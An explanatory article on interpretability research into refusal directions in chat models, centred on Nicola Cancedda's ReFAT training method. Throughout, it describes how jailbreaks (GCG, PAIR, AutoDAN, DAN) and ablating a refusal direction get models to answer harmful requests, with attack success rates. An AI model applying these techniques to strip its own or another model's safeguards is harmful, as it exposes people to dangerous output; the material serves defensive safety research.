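# Nicola Cancedda's refusal-feature work and how language models represent safety behaviour

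## What is a refusal feature?

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Meta's Llama answer most requests but usually refuse harmful ones, such as a request for instructions on building a bomb. A refusal feature is the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful requests and its average on harmless ones. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, showed that this difference largely controls whether a model refuses. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, then argued that jailbreaks, the manipulations that get a safety-trained model to comply with harmful requests, work by suppressing the refusal feature. Nicola Cancedda, a research scientist at Meta, is the last of the second paper's four authors.

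Language models learn to refuse late in training. A model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more targeted set of material, so that it follows instructions and declines harmful ones. Some developers give the model good answers to imitate, and others train it towards the answers that people prefer. Neither method specifies how the model should internally tell a harmful request from a harmless one. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what training produced. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

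### The residual stream and its directions

Nearly all current chat models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total is the residual stream. With $h_0$ for the token's starting vector, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ for what the two parts of layer $k$ add (attention, which moves information between tokens, and a second block that transforms it in place), the stream after layer $l$ is

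$$h_l = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{l} (a_k + m_k).$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and the layers pass information to one another only through it. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer deletes it. This lets researchers record the stream's vector at any depth, or alter it partway through and see how the change affects the remaining layers.

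The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, and a single entry seldom means anything by itself. Nothing in the architecture makes the axes for these entries special, because one could rotate the whole space, and the layers' weights with it, without changing the model's behaviour. So researchers look for directions, which need not line up with any axis. On a map, north-east is a direction although neither axis points that way, and every town has a position along it. A model's vector likewise has a position along any direction, and researchers hope that for some directions this position measures how strongly a concept is present.

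The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is that every concept a model uses lies along a direction, and there is good evidence against it. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that works in some settings. Work on the refusal feature depends only on the weak form, that *some* concepts lie along directions.

### A difference of two averages

To find the refusal feature, Yu and colleagues collected 500 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and 500 ordinary ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They ran both sets through a model and recorded the residual stream at the last token of the user's message, which they take to be the point where the model settles between refusing and complying. At each layer $l$ the feature is

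$$r^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h^{(l)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h^{(l)}(x).$$

Computing a refusal feature takes two averages and a subtraction, with no training. Harmful requests differ in topic, length and wording, but most of that variation averages out over hundreds of examples. The subtraction leaves whatever consistently separates the two sets. Ideally that is harmfulness, but it can also include any other trait that the harmful examples happen to share.

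A toy model with only two numbers in its residual stream makes the arithmetic visible. Say harmful requests average $(4, 1)$ and harmless ones average $(1, 1)$. The refusal feature is

$$r = (4,1) - (1,1) = (3,0).$$

It points along the first axis, and the unit vector in that direction is $\hat r = (1,0)$. Now a new request comes in at $(5, 2)$. Its position along the refusal direction is 5, further out than the average harmful request. Researchers can suppress the feature in two ways:

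- Removing it subtracts the whole component along $\hat r$: $(5,2) - 5\,(1,0) = (0,2)$.
- Resetting it subtracts the same component and then puts back the harmless average, which is 1: $(0,2) + 1\,(1,0) = (1,2)$.

Both methods leave the second number alone, so the vector keeps its other information about the request. Arditi and colleagues removed the feature, which puts the request at $(0, 2)$, to the left of the average harmless request and at a value that may rarely occur in ordinary use. Yu and colleagues reset it, which puts the request at $(1, 2)$, where it looks like a typical harmless request along this one direction. They did this because performance fell markedly in early small-scale experiments when they set the component to zero. They call their version refusal feature ablation, or RFA, and the name is used loosely for both.

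The reverse operation is simpler still. Adding $(3,0)$ to a harmless request at $(1,2)$ moves it to $(4,2)$, level with the average harmful one.

### Removing the direction, then adding it

Arditi and colleagues ran both operations on 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a difference of averages at every layer and at several token positions, which gave many candidate vectors. They then used a small validation set to choose the vector that best switched refusal off when removed and on when added, while disturbing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

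To test removal, the researchers used 100 harmful instructions from the JailbreakBench benchmark. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them, but after the researchers erased the direction throughout the network, the models refused less often and produced unsafe answers. The researchers scored each answer twice, once by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and once with Llama Guard 2, a separate Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. They needed the second score because an answer without a stock refusal phrase could still be gibberish.

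For the addition test, the researchers took 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, which the models normally answer, and added the vector at a single layer. The models began refusing these too. Asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

In the yoga reply, the model gave a safety reason for declining, though a bad one. This hints at an ambiguity in what the feature represents. Arditi and colleagues say that the name "refusal direction" describes what the vector does, and that the vector might represent something like "harm" or "danger", or have no plain-language interpretation. Yu and colleagues lean towards harm, describing the feature as a linear predictor of how harmful a request is.

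Removing the direction left general ability mostly intact. Llama-3 70B's score fell from 79.9 to 79.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 91.2 to 90.8 on a set of school mathematics problems. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods, on which the largest model in each family lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that some of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics models refuse to discuss.

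From the two tests, they conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Judging by their own results, "necessary" is too strong for at least one model family. Llama-2 could still resist most harmful requests without the direction when it had its default system prompt, a block of safety instructions placed before the user's message. They measured attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests a model answers harmfully, on 159 requests from a second benchmark, HarmBench. With the direction removed, Llama-2 70B answered 4.4% of the requests harmfully with the system prompt and 62.9% without it. The rate for Qwen 72B was near 78% either way.

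Arditi and colleagues presented the work at NeurIPS 2024, a major machine-learning conference. They offer it as an existence proof and warn that the findings may not apply to larger or proprietary models.

### Why a probe would not have been enough

An easier way to study refusal would have been to train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal vector and predicts some property of the input. In the toy model, a probe only needs to call a request harmful if the vector's first number exceeds 2.5. Even if that rule were right every time, it wouldn't show whether any later layer uses that number. Similarly, a fuel gauge predicts when a car will stop, but pushing the needle up does not keep the car running. Barez and colleagues note that a vector can carry leftovers from earlier processing that the rest of the model never uses, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*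 (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses for causal experiments to test.

Intervening on the vector answers the question the probe leaves open, but only if researchers both remove the direction and add it. If they had only removed it, refusals might have stopped because the operation damaged the model generally, or because it took out something that refusal and many other behaviours need. If they had only added it, the large artificial push might have triggered refusals through a mechanism that ordinary refusals never use. But adding something many behaviours need would not make a model refuse to discuss yoga, and blocking a mechanism that ordinary refusals don't use would not stop them. The nearly unchanged test scores also make general damage unlikely.

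Both tests have since become routine. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses them as a sanity check on the direction it extracted and finds, as expected, that models refuse less when the direction is removed and more when they are steered towards it. Removal also left the models' multiple-choice answers on hazardous-knowledge questions essentially unchanged, which is further evidence that it is fairly specific.

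Two directions in a model's internal vectors can predict a behaviour equally well but differ in how strongly they cause it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) gives the clearest example, for a behaviour related to safety refusal. It studies small models that face factual questions they cannot answer and either decline or make something up. Kazei took 30 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had answered wrongly and pushed the model's internal vector along a refusal direction just before the first word of the reply. When the push was slightly smaller than the vector's typical length, the share of replies that opened with refusal wording rose from 10% to 97%. Pushing along a direction that a probe used to predict correct answers gave no comparable control. A second refusal probe, fitted to a slightly different version of the same vectors, told refusals from wrong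 answers as accurately as the first but had half the causal effect.

In the same experiment, only 30% of the pushed replies ended up as refusals. The rest opened like one and then answered the question anyway, so a direction said to "control refusal" may often change only how a reply opens. The sample was small, at thirty questions, and Kazei did not test whether this direction is the same as the one for harmful requests, so the figure can't be assumed to hold for safety refusals. Still, the result is a good reason to judge whole answers, as Arditi and colleagues did with their second score, and not just opening phrases.

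The two tests also do not show that a direction is the only one. A model can hold the same information in several places. Barez and colleagues use refusal as their example of a concept that a single steerable direction may not fully capture, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues from experiments that a single direction does not fully capture refusal.

### Cancedda's part in this

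Nicola Cancedda is a research scientist and manager in London with FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research organisation, according to his undated Meta staff page. He previously held research and management posts at Xerox and Microsoft, and much of his older published work is on more traditional language processing, such as linking names in a text to the right database entries. The page lists his current focus as understanding how language models produce complex behaviours, to make the models safer and more efficient.

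Lei Yu, then a FAIR intern from the University of Toronto, was first author on the refusal-feature paper, with Nicola Cancedda, Karen Hambardzumyan and Virginie Do as co-authors.

Cancedda and three co-authors used the refusal feature described by Arditi and colleagues to build ReFAT, a training method that teaches a model to refuse even while its refusal feature is suppressed.

Cancedda and Yu soon applied the same subtraction to how models express uncertainty. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), with Cancedda as last author, took the difference between a model's average activations on questions it answers hesitantly and on questions it answers flatly. Adding this vector made Llama, Mistral and Qwen models hedge more, and subtracting it made them hedge less. A vector extracted from one set of trivia questions also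 worked on two others. The vector controls how unsure a model *sounds*. The researchers found that this was only moderately related to how unsure the model is, which they measured by how much its answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. Adjusting how unsure the models sounded to match how unsure they were cut confident false answers by about 30% in relative terms.

Cancedda is also last author on *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026), first posted in October 2025. Its method detects faulty reasoning steps from the pattern of influence among a model's internal features and corrects some of them by intervening on individual features.

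## What did Cancedda and his co-authors show?

Yu and colleagues posted the ReFAT paper in September 2024 and published it at ICLR 2025, another leading machine-learning conference. They tested both their account of jailbreaks and their training method on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, three open-weight chat models (models whose parameters anyone can download).

### Four jailbreaks push the same way

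The researchers chose four jailbreaks that outwardly have little in common. GCG appends a computer-optimised string of text to the request. PAIR uses a second language model to reword the request. AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and HumanJailbreaks is a fixed set of templates that people wrote.

They applied each attack to 400 harmful requests from HarmBench and kept the prompts that produced harmful answers. At every layer, they averaged the model's internal vectors for these prompts and subtracted the average for the same requests in plain form. This difference is the typical shift the attack causes. In the two-number toy model, if a plain request is at $(4,1)$ and its jailbroken version is at $(2,3)$, the shift is $(-2,2)$.

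They then compared each shift with the reverse of the refusal feature, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The toy shift has a similarity of 0.71 with the reversed feature $(-3,0)$. In all but the earliest layers of the real models, the shifts from all four attacks lined up with the reversed feature clearly more than chance would predict. In the upper layers, jailbroken prompts moved steadily closer to the cluster of harmless instructions.

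The shift an attack causes aligns only partly with the refusal direction. Yu and colleagues plot the cosine similarities on scales that run to about 0.5 for Llama and Mistral and about 0.8 for Gemma. At a cosine of 0.5, the refusal direction accounts for a quarter of the shift's squared length, so most of the shift is in other directions. Much of the rest may be irrelevant to refusal, since a jailbreak also changes a prompt's length, style and apparent topic, but geometry alone can't show which part of the shift makes the attack succeed.

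Later researchers found a similar drop. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that jailbreak prompts lower the similarity between a model's internal vector and its refusal direction. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a tool that splits the internal vector into many features, and finds that successful jailbreaks sharply reduce the ones tied to refusal. The features tied to harm behaved differently across models.

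### Putting the feature back

Yu and colleagues tested whether the drop in the refusal feature causes the harmful answers by rerunning the successful jailbreak prompts with the feature held at its average value for plain harmful requests. This removes the attack's effect along one direction and leaves its other effects in place. In the toy model, it moves the jailbroken prompt from $(2,3)$ to $(4,3)$. The success rates of all four attacks fell dramatically, and the researchers concluded that restoring the feature effectively disables the attacks.

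An obvious objection is that stopping an attack by adding a refusal signal doesn't show that the attack worked by suppressing that signal. Arditi and colleagues had already shown that adding the refusal direction makes models refuse harmless requests, so a strong refusal signal might force a refusal whatever the attack had done.

Restoration left the models' general performance almost unchanged. Llama's MMLU score went from 65.9 to 65.5, Mistral's from 58.9 to 58.1 and Gemma's from 52.0 to 51.8. A model that refused everything would presumably do far worse. But MMLU is weak evidence here. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues point out in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) that researchers usually run it without the chat template, the formatting that marks text as a conversation. They found a model that refused "Tell me a story" in chat but still looked capable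 on such benchmarks.

MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions that a judge model scores out of ten, is better evidence because it uses the chat template. Scores barely moved either: Llama's fell from 7.24 to 7.07, and Gemma's rose from 6.60 to 6.74. This counts against the handbrake objection, though it is somewhat hard to reconcile with the yoga refusal that Arditi and colleagues induced in Gemma 7B. The two teams computed and applied their vectors differently, which may explain the discrepancy. Restoring the feature on harmless requests and counting the refusals would have been a more direct check, but Yu and colleagues report no such count.

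### Is the mechanism universal?

Yu and colleagues call suppression of the refusal feature a "universal mechanism" in their abstract, but in their list of contributions they claim it only for "most existing" attack methods. The weaker claim fits the later evidence better.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured two directions in Llama-3.1-8B where Yu and colleagues had measured one. They took a harmfulness direction from the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction from the formatting tokens just after it. Then they looked at successful jailbreaks of three kinds:

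- DAN, which gives the model a persona, lowered the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal active.
- PAIR lowered the harmfulness signal while the refusal signal stayed active.
- CodeAttack, which disguises the request as code, lowered both.

Neither signal falls in all three cases. Qwen-2.5-7B showed similar patterns.

Some of this disagreement may come from where each team measured. Yu and colleagues computed their feature at the last token of the user's message, close to where Chua and colleagues measured harmfulness. If that feature is roughly the same as the harmfulness direction, PAIR behaves as Yu and colleagues found, and DAN becomes the exception. Either way, one direction doesn't cover every attack. The four attacks in the ReFAT paper do seem to share a component, and restoring it stops them, but four attacks on three models are too few to establish a universal mechanism.

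### A contest with 99 random pushes

Adversarial training teaches a model to resist attacks by training it on them. Ideally, it uses the worst-case attack, meaning the change of a given size that does the most damage, but finding that change usually requires a search that takes a lot of computation. Yu and colleagues wanted to know whether removing the refusal feature could replace the search.

Yu and colleagues took every HarmBench request that a model refused when asked directly and ran each one 100 times, altering the model's internal vectors slightly each time. They used a random vector in 99 runs and the refusal feature, scaled to the same length, in the other. They ranked the runs by how far each shifted the odds from a refusal towards a compliant answer. Refusal features from the last few layers ranked near the top, and the researchers concluded that removing the feature approximates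 the worst-case change to those vectors.

That conclusion goes too far. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to anything the model uses for refusal, so beating 99 of them is weak evidence. A vector found by search would be a better comparison. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) search for one by repeatedly adjusting the perturbation, within a size limit, to make a harmful answer more likely. Yu and colleagues did not include such a vector in their ranking. They did show that the refusal feature is an unusually damaging direction, which is enough to make it worth training against.

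The paper's notation for this test is also loose. The printed safety score divides the logarithm of the refusal's probability by the logarithm of the compliant answer's probability. Both logarithms are negative, so the score rises as refusal becomes less likely. The ranking formula then adds the refusal feature, which should encourage refusal, although the test requires subtracting it. Taken literally, the formulas give the top rank to a push that makes the model safer. The surrounding text describes the opposite, so these are probably errors in the write-up.

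### How ReFAT trains a model

The training data consists of 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, 5,000 ordinary conversations with helpful answers, and 150 examples from XSTest, a set that includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. Training makes one pass through the data, because further passes raised the average attack success rate in early trials. It works as follows:

1. Every four training steps, compute a fresh refusal feature for each layer from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. The model's weights keep changing, so an old feature would go stale.
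2. With a probability of one half, remove the feature from the model's activity on the harmful requests in the current batch, in roughly the last 75% of its layers.
3. Train the model to refuse those requests, and to answer the harmless ones helpfully with nothing removed.
4. Run the finished model normally. The removal happens only during training.

In simplified form, training minimises the average of

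$$
\begin{aligned}
L = &-\tfrac{1}{2}\log P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{harmful request, feature removed}) \\
&-\tfrac{1}{2}\log P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{harmful request}) \\
&-\log P(\text{helpful answer} \mid \text{harmless request}).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first term trains the model to refuse on other grounds. The second preserves ordinary refusals, and the third discourages the model from refusing everything.

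During training, Yu and colleagues left out the step that resets the feature to its average value for harmless requests, because it slowed training and helped little. Llama's activations for harmless requests are not near zero along the refusal direction, so a model could have learned to treat an unnatural zero there as a reason to refuse. This is unlikely to explain the method's success, because the trained models still refused most requests when the researchers attacked them by removing the feature and resetting it to the harmless average.

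### Results against other defences

Yu and colleagues compared ReFAT with four alternatives. Refusal training (RT) uses the same data but never removes the refusal feature. R2D2 trains on a changing pool of GCG prompts. CAT, from Xhonneux and colleagues, searches for harmful changes to the input token embeddings. LAT, from Sheshadri and colleagues, searches for harmful changes to the residual stream at several layers. Yu and colleagues tested LAT only on Llama, using a model that LAT's developers had already trained, and could not get R2D2 to train stably on Gemma.

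They attacked each model with 200 requests from HarmBench and 200 from AdvBench, and averaged the verdicts of three judge models. The table gives the Llama-3-8B results. All figures are percentages except the last column, which counts the forward and backward passes needed per training example. A forward pass runs the model once, and a backward pass computes how to adjust it.

| Defence | No attack | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-Jailbreaks | RFA | XSTest compliance | Passes (forward / backward) |
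|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.07 | 7.13 | 53.3 | 97.2 | 0 / 0 |
| RT | 4.91 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.45 | 7.22 | 50.8 | 96.4 | 1 / 1 |
| R2D2 | 4.77 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 1.30 | 6.27 | 43.9 | 90.2 | 2,566 / 6 |
| CAT | 7.39 | 11.8 | 16.1 | 0.77 | 7.98 | 36.5 | 96.6 | 11 / 11 |
| LAT | 3.25 | 9.06 | 20.7 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 45.0 | 98.0 | 11 / 11 |
| ReFAT | 7.60 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.85 | 5.54 | 10.4 | 97.6 | 1.5 / 1 |

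ReFAT's largest improvement is against RFA, the direct removal of the refusal feature. It cut the attack success rate from 53.3% to 10.4% on Llama, from 85.6% to 21.1% on Mistral and from 92.8% to 18.8% on Gemma. No other defence lowered the rate nearly as much, but ReFAT is also the only one trained against this attack.

ReFAT also did well against attacks that weren't used in its training, which are a fairer test. On Mistral, GCG's success rate fell from 63.5% to 16.6% and PAIR's from 69.7% to 21.8%. On Gemma, GCG's fell from 61.4% to 11.6% and PAIR's from 38.4% to 8.75%. With refusal training alone, GCG still succeeded 57.5% of the time on Mistral and 54.7% on Gemma, so the benefit comes from removing the feature during training, not just from more examples of refusals. ReFAT also resisted GCG better than R2D2 did, even though R2D2 trains on GCG attacks.

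ReFAT was not the best defence in every test. On Llama, GCG had a lower attack success rate against LAT (9.06%) and CAT (11.8%) than against ReFAT (13.3%), and every other defence had a lower rate than ReFAT when there was no attack. AutoDAN and HumanJailbreaks worked less often on the original Llama than simply asking, so their results are of little use for comparing defences. The small gaps may be noise, because ReFAT's evaluation had no repeated runs with different random seeds, according to a comparison table in *INSEP* (2026), which presents a later defence. Yu and colleagues also tuned ReFAT's settings but used the published defaults for R2D2 and CAT, because small changes often made those two methods much worse.

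LAT's scores also bear on the claim of a universal mechanism. The LAT model resisted GCG better than any other but gave harmful answers 45% of the time once its refusal feature was removed. If GCG works by suppressing that feature, a model that still depends on it should be easy for GCG to attack. Perhaps LAT makes the feature harder to suppress through a prompt, or perhaps GCG has to do more than suppress it. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) reports that LAT concentrated Llama-2-7B's representation of refusal. This left the model more vulnerable to the removal of its own refusal direction than ordinary safety fine-tuning or training against changes to the input vectors did.

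The models lost little usefulness after ReFAT training. Llama complied with 97.6% of XSTest's harmless but alarming-sounding requests, up from 97.2% before training. Compliance fell from 89.2% to 88.7% on Gemma and from 92.4% to 88.4% on Mistral. The 100 test requests came from the same collection as the 150 training examples, so this is a weak test of how the models handle unfamiliar requests. The researchers also counted refusals on 5,700 MMLU questions and found none for Llama, two for Mistral and six for Gemma.

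The method also takes little compute. It needs no backward passes beyond those of normal training, and recomputing the feature adds half a forward pass per example on average. Yu and colleagues report that it needs 1,700 times fewer total passes than R2D2, but that figure matches forward passes only ($2566/1.5 \approx 1711$). Counting forward and backward passes together gives $2572/2.5$, or about 1,030 times fewer. Pass counts are also only a rough guide to compute. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their own method needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours.

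### Where the trained model still fails

Removing the refusal feature from a model trained with ReFAT still changed its tone, but no longer stopped it from refusing. When the researchers removed the feature from the original Llama and asked how to steal someone's identity, it replied "A sneaky question!" and began listing steps. The ReFAT version also opened playfully, but then said it couldn't help.

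Some GCG prompts still worked. In one example, the trained Llama apologised in Italian and then supplied the attack code requested in the prompt. In another, it switched to very casual English and started explaining how to exploit a software vulnerability. Yu and colleagues observe that the model is less likely to refuse harmful requests in languages other than English and in under-represented colloquial English. They note that both are far from the standard Alpaca instructions they used to compute the feature, and recommend a more varied set. They report no failure rate, so it is unclear how much less often the model refuses in these cases.

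In their ethics statement, Yu and colleagues warn that more robust refusals could make people overconfident about a model's safety, and they call for continued red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to break a model. They also warn that an operator could use the same training to suppress content it merely dislikes. The algorithm would allow this because what counts as harmful depends entirely on which requests someone puts in the harmful set.

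## Is refusal one direction, and is it the same in every model?

ReFAT removes a single direction at each layer during training, so its usefulness depends on how much of refusal that direction accounts for. "Is refusal one direction?" can mean three things: whether changing one direction is enough to switch refusal on or off, whether changing other directions could do the same, and whether the direction represents harm or the act of refusing. The evidence suggests that changing one direction is usually enough to switch refusal off, that changing others can also work, and that models represent harm and refusal separately.

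### One direction is usually enough

In October 2026, Lee, Lee and colleagues repeated Arditi and colleagues' removal test on four open chat models in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. The unmodified models refused 92% to 99% of harmful requests. With the refusal direction removed at every layer, they refused 2% to 6%. Removing a random direction changed nothing. The researchers used different requests to compute the direction and to test the models.

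These figures count only fluent replies with a stock refusal phrase near the start, so they miss some safe replies. Across the study, 8,917 of 91,090 replies to harmful requests had no stock refusal phrase but still got a "safe" rating from a separate classifier.

Adding the direction is a cruder way to control refusal. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful examples until the models stopped refusing, then added the original refusal direction back. On Llama-3.1-8B, their best attempt raised the refusal rate to 37%, compared with 92% before fine-tuning. One attempt on a Qwen model reached 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of plainly harmless requests, up from none before fine-tuning.

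### Other directions work too

A difference of averages gives one direction per layer, so it can't show whether others exist. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by training them. They started with a random vector and adjusted it repeatedly, without changing the model's weights, until removing it switched refusal off and adding it switched refusal on, with little effect on other answers. Arditi and colleagues had looked for the same properties in their candidates.

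They then extended the search from single vectors to concept cones, sets of directions that all control the same behaviour. An $N$-dimensional cone consists of every mixture of $N$ perpendicular basis vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ with no negative weights:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \right\} \setminus \{0\}.$$

If one basis vector points east and the other north, the cone contains every direction from east to north. The weights can't be negative, because reversing a refusal vector would discourage refusal. The search tests random mixtures as well as the basis vectors, so the directions in between have to work too.

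Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. The models came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families and had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. To check each cone, they drew 256 random directions from it, removed each one separately and measured how often the model then answered harmful requests. Some directions controlled refusal much better than others, and larger cones contained more that worked poorly. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, performance dropped sharply beyond four dimensions. Five is therefore a rough limit on the number of dimensions the search could find.

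Five perpendicular vectors could still each have a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ with one underlying direction. But removing one of them would take away only a fifth of the signal along that direction, so a shared direction would explain the results only if losing a fifth of the signal were enough to stop a refusal.

Later layers can also link directions that start out perpendicular. When the researchers trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the ordinary one, removing either direction weakened the other in later layers. They therefore tightened the search to require that removing one direction leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer. Several directions met this condition, though each new one worked less well than the last. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, removing more of them together kept raising the attack success rate, but it took four to exceed the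 rate from removing the ordinary direction. The ordinary direction therefore has a strong effect on refusal, but some of refusal depends on other directions.

Prompts can also reach those other routes. The researchers used GCG to find text that suppressed one of the independent directions, and the resulting prompts jailbroke the model 36% of the time. This counts against the claim that jailbreaks share a single mechanism. But all the searches used the same target answers, which the researchers had produced with the ordinary refusal direction. They acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

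### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of request, using Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. The categories included hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, questions that treat the model as a person, tasks beyond its abilities and questions too incomplete to answer.

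In Gemma, the directions for two different categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and crime nearly coincided, at 0.92, while those for general safety refusals and incomplete questions were close to perpendicular, at 0.13. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because directions computed from separate samples of the same category had average similarities above 0.95.

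Yet strengthening any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse more requests, and the effects were similar except at medium strength. At low strength, Gemma refused 89% to 97% of the harmful test requests and 20% to 29% of the harmless ones, depending on the direction. At high strength, it refused almost everything, so any two directions would look alike. At medium strength, it refused 38% to 82% of the harmless requests. The directions therefore aren't interchangeable at a fixed strength, though this may only be because some are more potent than others.

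The directions differed more clearly in how they made the model refuse. When a model was pushed along the direction for incomplete questions and asked how to steal money from an old lady, it replied that it didn't understand. The effect was strongest in Gemma. With the direction for questions that treat the model as a person, all of Gemma's refusals cited its own limitations, while Llama and Qwen still cited safety most often.

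Removing a single safety direction cut Gemma's refusal rate to between 0 and 0.15 on the safety categories, but Gemma still refused many other requests. Joad and colleagues report a remaining rate of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for four non-safety categories, although their detailed results range from 0.11 to 0.49. Only Gemma's rates, which fell from 1.0 to between 0.34 and 0.45, are a true before-and-after comparison, because the team chose test requests that Gemma had originally refused. The drop means the safety direction also contributes to refusals unrelated to safety.

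The team used a sparse autoencoder to split the internal vector into features, to explain how such different directions can have such similar effects. At each of three layers in Gemma, they listed the 1,000 features that best separated refused requests from answered ones in each category. Depending on the layer, between 878 and 893 features were on all 11 lists. They conclude that refusals draw on a shared core of features, plus some specialised ones for particular topics or styles, such as legal disclaimers. Each category's direction would then be a different mixture of largely the same features.

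That overlap probably overstates the size of the core. Most categories used the same pool of harmless requests for comparison, which by itself makes the lists more alike. The lists are also long, given that the team needed only ten features to steer a model.

A discrepancy between the paper's main results and its appendix weakens another piece of evidence for the core. In the main results, a direction built from a rotating sample of all 11 categories overturned 69.5% to 87.1% of refusals, far more than most single-category directions. In the appendix, those figures are for other ways of choosing the examples, and the rotating sample overturned only 35% to 46% on average. The choice of examples seems to matter a great deal. In Gemma, one direction from a safety dataset called WildGuardMix overturned 1.8% of refusals, while a direction from 32 differently selected harmful requests in the same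 dataset overturned 75.8%. So when a direction fails to stop refusals, the cause may be a poor sample rather than a separate mechanism.

### Harm, or the act of refusing?

If a model refuses every harmful request in a sample and answers every harmless one, the difference of averages can't separate harm from refusal. Separating them requires harmful requests that the model answers or harmless ones that it refuses.

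In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used such cases to compare a model's internal vectors at two positions in the prompt. Vectors at the last token of the user's instruction clustered by whether the request was harmful. Vectors at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that closes the user's turn, clustered by whether the model would refuse. Each position gives its own direction, and adding either one can make a model refuse a harmless request.

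To tell the two directions apart, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answers "No" to this question when the request is harmless. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it unchanged.

The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than trigger refusal phrases, since a push towards refusing should favour "No". The second is harder to interpret because "No" is both the correct answer and a typical way to refuse, so the refusal direction would favour it even if it had changed the model's judgement.

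Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal without reversing the model's internal signal of harmfulness, which fits what Chua and colleagues saw with the DAN persona attack. Zhao's team built a detector that reads the harmfulness signal directly, and it matched or beat the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 8B across different jailbreak methods.

Models represent harm and refusal separately, but the two are connected. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that suppressing harm features also suppresses refusal features later in the network, in both Gemma and Llama. This suggests that the model represents harm first and then refusal, so a direction can capture either one, depending on where researchers measure it.

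Language models seem to gain most of their ability to recognise harm during pretraining, with safety training mainly teaching them to act on it. Lee and colleagues trained probes to tell harmful from harmless requests in three base models, which had no safety training, and in the chat models built from them. They scored each probe by how often it rated a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Probes scored 0.907 to 0.944 in the base models and 0.946 to 0.976 in the chat models. Simple word statistics reached about 0.84, so vocabulary explains much of the probes' success.

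The same study found that removing the refusal direction at only the final layer eliminated refusals. At that point the model has little left to compute except the next word, so removing the direction there probably stops it from writing a refusal without changing its assessment of harm.

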